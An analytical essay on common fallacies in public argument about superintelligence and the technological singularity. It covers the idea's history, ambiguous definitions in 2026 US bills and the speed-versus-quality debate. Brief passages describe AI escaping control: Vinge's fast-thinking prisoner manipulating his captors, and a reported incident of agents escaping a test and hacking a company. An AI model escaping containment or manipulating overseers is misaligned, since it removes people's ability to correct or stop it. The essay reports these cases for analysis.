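# Common fallacies in public debate about superintelligence and the technological singularity, and their effect on policy

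## The debate, its terms and what counts as a fallacy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a hypothetical machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. The breadth of the definition matters because computers have beaten people at narrow tasks for decades. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist and critic of Bostrom, gives arithmetic and chess as examples, and adds that Bostrom concedes that one of his versions of the definition is vague.

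Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. It means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Writers use the term loosely, and some admit it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the debate from Georgetown University's government department, Fisher and Severini (2025) say they have no very precise definition in mind.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of improvements in machine intelligence that might carry the world from AGI to superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set one off. The process behind it, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence,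 becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as synonyms. It helps to keep the terms separate, because the first refers to a proposed cause and the second to its consequences for human foresight.

People have debated superintelligence and the technological singularity in public for some sixty years, and both believers and sceptics rely on a small set of faulty inferences. These errors matter outside academia because legislators must decide whether to act on the conclusions, which nobody can yet check by observation.

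### From von Neumann to Bostrom

The idea is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. By 1909 Adams expected the rate of technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history. The remark is a single sentence among personal anecdotes. It gives no date or mechanism, doesn't mention intelligent machines, and leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word. Later writers have read more into it. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden,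 2016), a report for policymakers, says von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival, which is a much stronger claim than Ulam's. Ulam also recalls that von Neumann thought a new calamity extremely likely almost immediately after the Second World War, and that he was wrong.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and he argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

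*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects other forecasts from the same years that, like Good's, proved wrong. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1961 Claude Shannon expected something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen. The disappointment affected policy. In 1973 the Lighthill report, commissioned by the British government, took a very negative view of the field's prospects, as did an American counterpart, and funding fell sharply in both countries.

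The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge turned Good's argument into a thesis about the limits of prediction. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, describes a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed several routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He also wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain it, and runaway progress would never start. But if the singularity can happen, he wrote,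 it will, because each advance brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He describes the singularity as a period, rather than a single moment, in which technological change is so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145*, 2011). He based the prediction on the idea that information technology improves exponentially, that is, at a constant percentage rate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported that he expected the singularity around 2045.

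Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) changed the emphasis from wonder to danger. The book examines how a superintelligent system might emerge, behave and threaten humanity, and Fisher and Severini credit it with a huge influence on elite opinion about existential risk. In 2009 Bostrom had written that a radical transformation of humanity would require present trends in technology to continue and superintelligence to be feasible. He thought both likely and neither guaranteed. Fisher and Severini call this view "weak transformationalism", in contrast to the "strong" kind held by his predecessors Vinge and Kurzweil, who considered the transformation inevitable. One doubtful premise is enough to refute a claim that the transformation is inevitable, but it only makes the weaker claim somewhat less likely.

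### Who argues in late 2026

Leaders of AI laboratories now use the word "singularity" more freely than most academics have. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", although he described one steep curve with no decisive tipping point. Elon Musk said the same month that it had arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun in 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said humanity is in its "foothills".

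The systems that these people build hold long conversations, write and repair software, solve hard mathematical problems and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, often with little supervision. Their performance is uneven across tasks, and informed people disagree about whether any current system is AGI. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires much more than AGI. Wilks's point about chess still holds, because superhuman results even in many domains do not amount to superiority in virtually all of them.

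Fisher and Severini divide the field into "transformationalists", who expect AGI soon and expect it to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", a mixed group who share little beyond the belief that AI will not meet these expectations. The transformationalists include both people who fear extinction and people who look forward to abundance. Fisher and Severini attribute much of the disagreement between the two camps to non-technical questions: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technologies usually follow over the long run.

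Policymakers hear conflicting claims about advanced AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement on the risk of extinction, signed by many prominent AI researchers. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited such warnings in proposing steps towards global governance of AI. Yet Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy conversations often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the large companies pursue it in earnest. Fisher and Severini observe that political leaders often defer to the AI community on such questions. Leaders have a practical reason to do so, since regulation needs the companies' cooperation. But knowing how today's models work gives only limited insight into a system that does not yet exist, so the arguments themselves need checking,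 whoever makes them.

### What makes an argument a fallacy

Some arguments fail because of their logical form. One example is "If AGI were near, investment would be high; investment is high; so AGI is near." An argument of this form can have true premises and a false conclusion, whatever its subject. An informal fallacy, which is harder to catch, persuades even though its premises do not support its conclusion. The fault is in its content, as when a word changes meaning halfway through or the argument needs a premise that nobody has stated.

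The remedy is a slow process of stating the conclusion, writing out the premises, finding the one that is missing or false, and asking what would repair the argument. People tend to skip the last step, but without it they are scoring points rather than analysing the argument.

Good's most famous line makes a convenient specimen. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", and the collection of quotations at organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* puts a full stop there. In that form the argument runs:

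1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Inventing things is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be a better inventor than any person.
4. Therefore, once such a machine exists, people need never invent anything again.

Steps 1 to 3 are about what the machine can do, and step 4 is about what people will need. To connect them, the argument needs another premise, that humanity will be able to use the machine's inventions as it chooses. A machine might be a superb inventor and still invent nothing useful, or invent things people would much rather not have.

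Good saw this. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) quotes his sentence in full, including the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Elsewhere in the same paper, Good repeats the claim about the last invention without that condition. The condition makes the argument much better but much less reassuring, because the argument then depends on a claim about control that needs its own defence. Vinge rejected that claim, writing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. His analogy doesn't settle whether people could control such a machine, but that is the right question for him and Good to disagree about.

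A sceptic who spots the gap between steps 3 and 4 might conclude that machines will never take over human invention. This is also a common mistake, known as the argument from fallacy, in which someone rejects a conclusion because one argument for it is bad. People often make bad arguments for true conclusions, so refuting an argument removes only the support it gave. If a legislator put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, raised it to 20 after hearing an argument, and then learned that the argument was worthless, the sensible estimate would be 5 per cent again, not zero.

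Sceptics can fairly point out that if able people have looked for a good argument for decades and every one they have offered has proved unsound, that is some evidence against the conclusion. How strong the evidence is depends on how easy a good argument would have been to find if the conclusion were true. It might well have been hard to find for a claim about machines that nobody has built.

Müller goes further in the other direction. He argues that even someone who finds the case against the singularity compelling may be wrong, and that with stakes this high the risk deserves discussion even if its probability is very low. This seems a fair reason for discussion, but it doesn't justify much more. The same reasoning would justify attention to any imagined catastrophe, however implausible, if it were terrible enough. Some minimum probability is therefore needed, and to set it we have to return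 to the arguments about the singularity.

Someone with a list of fallacies can avoid the question by labelling every paragraph an opponent writes, without ever committing to a view on how likely anything is. People can also apply the labels to reasonable arguments. Textbooks list relying on experts, reasoning by analogy and extending a trend as fallacies, but governments need all three to make policy. Whether they mislead depends on the case, for instance on whether the experts know about the specific subject or whether anything is likely to change the trend. Anyone who compiles a list of fallacies also has to choose whose errors to include.

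### Eden's list and Mitchell's

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, wrote a report on the AI debate for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, and funded the research himself. He complained that the public debate over AI had become a dispute about whether to have the debate at all. Newspapers announced killer robots, and an American think tank, which he does not name, had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He set out to help policymakers tell arguments with merit from misconceptions.

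Eden had organised conference sessions on the singularity in 2009 and 2010, and in 2013 he and three colleagues published a volume of essays with short rebuttals by known critics. From this work he drew eight conclusions. He found that careful accounts of the singularity share the elements of acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence, but that the word covers two very different scenarios, one about machines and one about enhanced people. He argued that the film *Terminator* is not a scientific hypothesis, and that critics who attack its plot have not addressed the scholarly literature. He also held that the danger lies in machines that are indifferent to people, not hostile to them, and that safeguards for AI are no stranger than safeguards for nuclear energy or genetic engineering.

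Eden spends nearly all of his report defending people who worry about AI, and he says that it concentrates on false arguments used "to dismiss AI concerns and delegitimise the debate". He pays far less attention to enthusiasts' exaggerations. He does give sceptics some room, crediting the physicist Eric Chaisson with a powerful counterargument, which accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but denies that the next step would matter more than earlier leaps in complexity. Some of his evidence for agreement among experts is weak. He reports that none of the participants in his conference track in Barcelona argued for ignoring AI risks, but people who dismiss the subject were unlikely to attend. He closes by pleading that the issues are too important to leave to academics and experts or to the speculation of pundits and amateurs, but these groups include most of the people who might discuss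 them.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has the opposite target. In a 2021 paper, she attributes the field's repeated cycles of extravagant promise and collapse to four assumptions about intelligence that make even experts overconfident about progress. Her examples are wrong forecasts, including Musk's 2019 promise of a million self-driving Teslas in 2020. She wrote before the current generation of systems, so her remarks on what machines cannot do are more dated than her analysis of why people misjudge them.

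Eden's list is about whether the dangers deserve attention, while Mitchell's is about how soon human-level AI will come. A minister who had read only Eden would be wary of anyone who dismisses the risks, and one who had read only Mitchell would distrust anyone who names a date. Both could be right, because human-level AI could take much longer than the laboratories expect and still be dangerous when it arrives.

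## Different meanings of "singularity" and "superintelligence"

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the argument seems to go through when it does not. The slip is hard to see when the two senses are related, as they are here:

1. Technology is changing faster and faster, so a singularity is under way.
2. Nobody can foresee what lies beyond a singularity.
3. Therefore nobody can foresee what AI will do over the next ten years, and planning for it is pointless.

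In step 1 "singularity" means rapid change, and in step 2 it means a limit on human foresight. Using the first meaning in both steps exposes the fault, because step 2 then becomes "nobody can foresee what lies beyond a period of rapid change". This is false, since chip makers planned for decades around rapid improvement in their own chips. Anyone defending the argument would have to show separately that this particular change will produce minds whose choices people cannot anticipate.

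Altman's remark that the singularity has begun can lead to the same mistake. He meant rapid technological progress, but a listener who learned the word from Vinge would take the remark as a claim about the limits of prediction.

### Three schools

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided views of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest claim and a bold one.

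The accelerating change school, which Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technology helps to produce more technology. Its bold claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when important inventions, including human-level AI, will arrive. The event horizon school, which he associated with Vinge, starts from the idea that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange. Its bold claim is that only a mind at least as smart could predict what such a mind would do, so the future after its arrival is wholly unpredictable. The intelligence explosion school began with Good and includes Yudkowsky himself. Its bold claim is that each improvement in machine intelligence would lead to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process would continue far past human level before physical limits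 stopped it.

The bold claims conflict, though the modest ones are broadly compatible. Suppose a forecaster extends today's computing trends to describe life in 2099, long after he expects superhuman AI. Vinge's followers would object that he is trying to predict what minds smarter than his own will do. Good's followers would object that the trend reflects the pace of human researchers and would no longer hold once machines did the research.

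These two groups of critics also disagree with each other. People who expect an intelligence explosion make claims about what comes after it, for instance that the outcome will depend on the goals the builders give the machine. They could not justify such claims if nothing could be predicted. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, which suggests that some prediction is possible. The event horizon claim that nothing can be predicted is therefore too strong, though the details would be hard to foresee.

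Someone who combines Kurzweil's dates, Vinge's claim that we can't predict what follows the singularity, and Good's rapid intelligence explosion gets a vivid picture of the future, but no single argument supports all of it.

### Machines or enhanced people

Eden's three shared elements, acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, fit most of the serious literature, but they are loosely defined. Eden lists several things that different writers expect to accelerate: intelligence (Good), computation per dollar (Kurzweil), economic growth (the economist Robin Hanson) and the density of energy flow (Chaisson). Evidence that one of these is accelerating isn't evidence about the others. The discontinuity may last a few hours or several decades. And since Eden claims only that all "careful" accounts have the three features, he could dismiss a counterexample as careless.

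Eden's distinction between a singularity of machines and one of enhanced people is more useful. The second would come from people merging with technology, which writers call intelligence amplification. Eden describes the machine version as often dystopian and the human version as usually utopian, with an end to disease, ageing and hunger, and he complains that journalists mix them up. A minister who hears that the singularity may cure ageing, and then that it may end the human race, might not realise that these predictions are about different events and conclude that experts disagree.

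Eden separates hope from fear too neatly, though, since either kind of singularity could be good or bad. Many people who expect superintelligent machines also expect them to cure diseases, and a small group of enhanced people could be very bad for everyone else.

### The mathematical singularity and the metaphor

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving well. For example, 1 divided by *x* is 10 at *x* = 0.1, 1,000 at *x* = 0.001, and undefined at zero. Physicists encounter a singularity when the equations of general relativity give an infinite density at the centre of a black hole. Water spiralling down a drain is a more familiar example. A rough formula makes the water's speed a constant divided by its distance from the centre, which implies infinite speed at the centre. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so the infinity shows where the formula fails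 because it leaves something out.

Some growth formulas reach infinity on a finite date, but an exponential curve never does, so the growth that most writers have in mind contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. The idea of a limit on prediction comes from a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from inside which no light escapes. The horizon lies some distance from the singularity, which is at the centre. Public discussion combines the infinity of the singularity with the impossibility of seeing past the horizon, and the result sounds more like physics than it is. Ulam was careful to recall only the "appearance" of a singularity.

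### Should people drop the concept?

An argument published in the journal *Philosophy and Technology* in 2023 recommends abandoning the concept altogether. Its target is the view that a technological singularity is likely soon and that people should act now to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. It takes the form of a trilemma, which leaves the believer three options and finds each of them unacceptable:

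- If believers mean "singularity" literally, they are talking about an artefact of equations that probably never occurs in nature.
- If they mean it as a metaphor for radical change, they rely on curves of past progress, and the same data fit growth that later levels off. The evidence therefore does not favour their hypothesis over its rival.
- If the word has neither a literal nor a metaphorical sense, their claims are meaningless.

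Careful authors define their terms, which answers much of this criticism, and few serious writers expect an infinite quantity of anything. Critics who object to the metaphor also object to the evidence, but data can fail to support a claim only if the claim means something. Their objection is therefore a reason to have less confidence in the hypothesis, not to drop the concept. Good's argument rests on the idea that a machine able to design better machines would do so, rather than on historical curves.

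The philosopher David Chalmers takes a middle position, in which machine intelligence never becomes infinite but quickly rises far above the human level. Under the trilemma, he must choose between the literal sense and the metaphor, but this seems wrong. In a simple model of a bridge shaken at its natural frequency, the swings grow without limit. An engineer who reads the model doesn't expect infinite swings, but she still closes the bridge because the real swings could be dangerously large.

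The trilemma works better as advice about words. Hanson uses "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the arrival of farming and of industry. The 2023 argument is that Hanson, like Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, makes the word mean whatever he likes, and could simply write "departure from prior trends". This is a good objection, because a definition in a philosophy paper does not reach people who come across the word in a newspaper or a parliamentary hearing. The case for eliminating the concept also leaves open that superhuman machines may arrive and that governments should plan for advanced AI. A policy document could therefore drop the word "singularity" and lose very little, provided it stated the particular hypothesis behind the concern.

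### "Superintelligence is arriving"

Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote late in 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". This could mean at least four things, and different evidence would confirm each.

The claim could be about a name. Wang runs a division called Superintelligence Labs, and if the company used the word "superintelligence" in a product's name, a press release would be enough to confirm the claim.

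It could mean that AI systems outperform experts at some tasks. Fair comparisons on stated tasks confirm this, and chess computers were already outperforming experts in the 1990s. Wang was apparently responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, while working with the company's Claude model. The proof was unverified. If other mathematicians had confirmed it, it would have been impressive evidence of skill at mathematics, but much weaker evidence of skill at medicine, diplomacy or running a school.

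On the third reading, a superintelligent system is better than the best people at virtually everything. This is close to Bostrom's definition and to Wang's own description of AI "vastly outperforming the best humans" in nearly every field. No single success could confirm the claim, so evaluators would need results from a wide range of domains, including work that takes months and has no answer key, and they should let sceptics choose many of the tests. A few odd failures wouldn't refute the claim, because the definition requires superiority at "virtually" everything, but a whole field in which good professionals still did better would count heavily against it.

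Finally, the sentence could mean that a system is arriving that people cannot control. The evidence for this would be that determined attempts to correct the system or shut it down had failed. Control is a separate question from ability, since a simple computer worm may spread beyond anyone's control and a brilliant system might do as its operators ask. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that Senator Bernie Sanders cited when he proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI did lose control of the agents, but it then moved to contain them, and the incident did not show that they were better than people at everything. A columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology site, argues that such incidents may reveal careless deployment and weak security. This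 is fair, but carelessness could also cause people to lose control of a much more capable system.

Suppose a legislator is certain that machines beat experts at some tasks, thinks it 30 per cent likely that they will be better at virtually everything by 2030, and puts the chance of a permanent loss of control by then at 10 per cent. If asked whether superintelligence is arriving, she could honestly give any of the three figures. A campaigner who quotes her certainty to support an emergency law against loss of control misrepresents her view, and so does a lobbyist who quotes her 10 per cent as doubt about the machines' abilities. Denials can be ambiguous in the same way. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming", and whether a new mathematical proof by a machine counts against her claim depends on which of the three she was denying.

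### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

By the time Wang wrote his post, the United States government had already adopted the word as an official name for AI in general. On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump ordered "artificial intelligence" renamed "super intelligence", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. A week later he told reporters that AI is "not artificial" and that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, "loves" the new name, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’*.

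The executive order that followed defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing federal law calls artificial intelligence. Business Today quotes the definition in *'AI is like fake news'*. Roughly, it covers machine-based systems, such as spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. The order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a definition for Congress to enact, so the official meaning may change again.

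*Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) pointed out that scientists already use the term for something far beyond current systems. *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some academics thought the name exaggerated what AI can do, while others dismissed it as marketing. The exaggeration can easily lead to a fallacy: federal agencies already use Super Intelligence; superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains; so federal agencies already use machines that exceed the best human performance in virtually all domains. Each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but the conclusion is absurd. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by reasoning that because "super intelligence" is a marketing term, warnings about superintelligence must be marketing too.

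On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies agreed on some rules for corporate governance, but someone who knew only the title might think they had agreed on rules for machines that surpass humanity.

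After Trump's summit with Xi, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said both sides had agreed to the term. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but Beijing's own statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless while both governments are only talking about AI in general. It would matter in a treaty that limited "super intelligence", because one side could read the text as covering every AI system and the other as covering only machines that do not yet exist.

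### How bills define superintelligence

Legislators who want to regulate superintelligence have to say what it is. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal did so in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill that would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. A system counts as superintelligent only if it has, or could easily acquire, all of these characteristics:

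1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, which would pose grave risks to humanity.

Sanders and Casar's summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released in September 2026, uses some of the same language very differently. A system meets its definition if it can either "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. One of these conditions also appears in Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, but there it is only one of several that a system must meet.

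Three imaginary systems show how much depends on "and" and "or". Assume that nobody could easily modify them.

| Imaginary system | Bostrom's definition | Hawley and Blumenthal | Sanders and Casar's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people across most tasks, but can do only short, supervised jobs | No | No | Yes |
| Could overthrow a government, but is poor at most other tasks | No | No | Yes |
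| Far better than the best people at virtually everything, but unable to modify itself | Yes | No | Yes |

The first row describes something close to AGI. A legislator with Bostrom's definition in mind could vote to ban superintelligence and unintentionally ban human-level AI. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison. The definition matters less in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, where a developer's duties depend on how much computing power it used to train a system. Superintelligence appears in that bill mainly as something the testing programme must monitor and report on.

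The ban's sponsors have described superintelligence in different ways. On the day they released the summary, Sanders's office referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition required a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* adds that the system must surpass people "across most fields". In an interview transcribed by Grabien as *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar instead described superintelligence as AI too powerful for people to control or turn off.

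Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" excludes systems that only equal people from that part of the definition. The wording doesn't specify by how much a system must exceed people, or whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

There is a respectable argument for a wide definition of superintelligence. If AI systems could go from human level to far beyond it in a few months, a ban that applied only at the end of that period would come too late, so legislators would have to stop development earlier. But this is an argument for banning AGI as a precaution, and it depends on how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence. Its supporters should make that case openly, because voters who fear superintelligence have not yet agreed to a ban on AGI.

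## Thinking faster and thinking better

People who expect AGI to turn into superintelligence within months often start from the speed of computers. Their argument has four steps:

1. Computers keep getting faster.
2. An AI system on a faster computer thinks faster.
3. A system that thinks faster is more intelligent.
4. More intelligence speeds up technological progress in the same proportion, so doubling the speed of computers doubles the pace of progress.

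Step 1 has been true for decades, and step 2 is roughly true of any program moved unchanged to a faster machine. Step 3 equates fast thinking with good thinking. Step 4 assumes that only thinking takes time. Showing that the system also thinks better would repair step 3, but step 4 could still be wrong because progress has to wait for laboratories, factories or officials.

### Speed, numbers and quality

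*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is strongest on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do, much as people do work that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

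Different forms of superintelligence are good at different things. A person who worked ten times faster than normal would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten people searching for it would find it only a little sooner than one, though they may bring ten kinds of knowledge. A company that ran a million copies of a human-level system would have an enormous workforce, but that wouldn't mean any copy could have an idea that no human could.

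Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same tasks. This may be right, but it leaves open how long a fast system would take to build a better one, which is usually the point in dispute. In an essay for Edge, he wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter even more than processing power and memory, although they are harder to predict. Forecasters have good records of chip speeds but no comparable record of how good a mind is, so it is tempting to present a forecast of speed as a forecast of intelligence.

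### The fast dog

In the best-known illustration of the difference, Vinge imagined a dog whose mind ran very fast and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it human insight. He called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak" superhumanity, and a better kind of mind "strong" superhumanity. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

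Just before the dog example, Vinge describes a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. For each year the prisoner spends planning, about 32 seconds pass for them. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, within some years of his own time, could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Speed helps the prisoner enormously because he can already plan and persuade, which the dog cannot do at any speed.

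One argument the computer scientist Toby Walsh made against the singularity is that thinking faster is not enough to make a mind more intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) wrote that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training as well as speed. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway growth would follow.

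*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) offers two replies: a machine might form more powerful mental representations than people do, and engineers might copy a human brain in software. The first reply agrees with Walsh's point, since better representations improve the quality of thinking. The second is stronger, because a copied brain would start with a person's abilities rather than a dog's, but it works only if engineers learn to copy brains. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy matched Walsh's arguments with similar ones he had himself published a year before Walsh. Yampolskiy had also weighed the evidence on the other side and leaned towards expecting a singularity.

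Sceptics overreach if they conclude from the dog example that faster hardware cannot make AI more intelligent. In the example, only the speed of the dog's mind changes. AI developers also use faster hardware to train larger models on more data, which produces a different system. Walsh himself credits the successes of deep learning largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, both of which need more processing power. Vinge also remarked that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. When a company announces that it has ten times as much computing power, it helps to ask whether the company will run the old model faster or train a new one.

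### The speed explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. He then distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which human-level machines design faster processors, start running on them, and so finish the next design sooner.

Chalmers quotes a version of the speed explosion that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and no longer endorses. Computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once machines are the designers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months:

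2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If physics allowed it, the designers would be thinking infinitely fast after four years, but they would be no cleverer than at the start. Chalmers accepts that physical laws would stop the process somewhere, but thinks the limit is probably far above human speed. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, though he notes that they would work particularly well together.

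The sum stays below four years only if every part of the work speeds up along with the designers. Suppose that each new processor also spends six months in a factory, which faster thinking cannot shorten. Ten doublings would then take about nine years instead of four. After that, speed would keep doubling about every six months, which is still extraordinary, but it would never become infinite.

### How slow steps limit the total

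Computer engineers call the general form of this limit Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time and AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*. That share now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a ten-month project consists of eight months of analysis and coding and two months of waiting for test results, so that *p* is 0.8. If AI does the analysis and coding ten times faster, they take 0.8 months and the project takes 2.8, an overall speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did them instantly, the two months of waiting would remain, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 5.

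| Share of the work that AI speeds up (*p*) | Overall speed-up if *s* = 10 | Limit as *s* grows without bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

The fivefold limit can rise because *p* can grow, which the table suggests is the best reply to anyone who treats the limit as permanent. If AI learned to do most of the remaining fifth of the project, raising *p* to 0.95, the limit would rise from 5 to 20.

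Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, accepts that Amdahl's law applies to AI research and reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. But it argues that research taste, meaning judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust, may be another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire.

Anthropic has suggestive evidence for this. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, compared the models' answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But the human choice was known to be poor in these cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the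 models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

Some steps are slow for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election date fixed by a constitution. The limit on how much intelligence can speed up progress therefore differs between fields, and a speed-up in mathematics is a poor guide to the speed-up in medicine.

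### Many attempts at the same problem

Speed can also buy something that looks from outside like a new ability. Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in a hundred. If *q* is its chance of success on each attempt, it fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 0.01 and *n* = 500, this is about 99 per cent. If *q* is only 1 in 10,000, then 500 attempts give a chance of about 5 per cent. But a system that runs a hundred times faster can make 50,000 attempts in the same time, which brings the chance back to about 99 per cent. Someone who saw only the final answers might think the faster system had learned something.

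More attempts do not help the dog at chess, because its *q* is zero. The attempts must also be independent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a problem is beyond the system, no number of attempts can raise its chance of success above 70 per cent.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right (*q* = 0.01), 500 attempts produce about 5 right answers and 495 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every right answer and 2 per cent of the wrong ones will pass about 10 wrong answers, twice the number of right ones. Software can check a formal mathematical proof almost without error, so mathematicians can make good use of a fast machine that is usually wrong. Such a machine would be less useful in foreign policy, where no comparably reliable checker exists.

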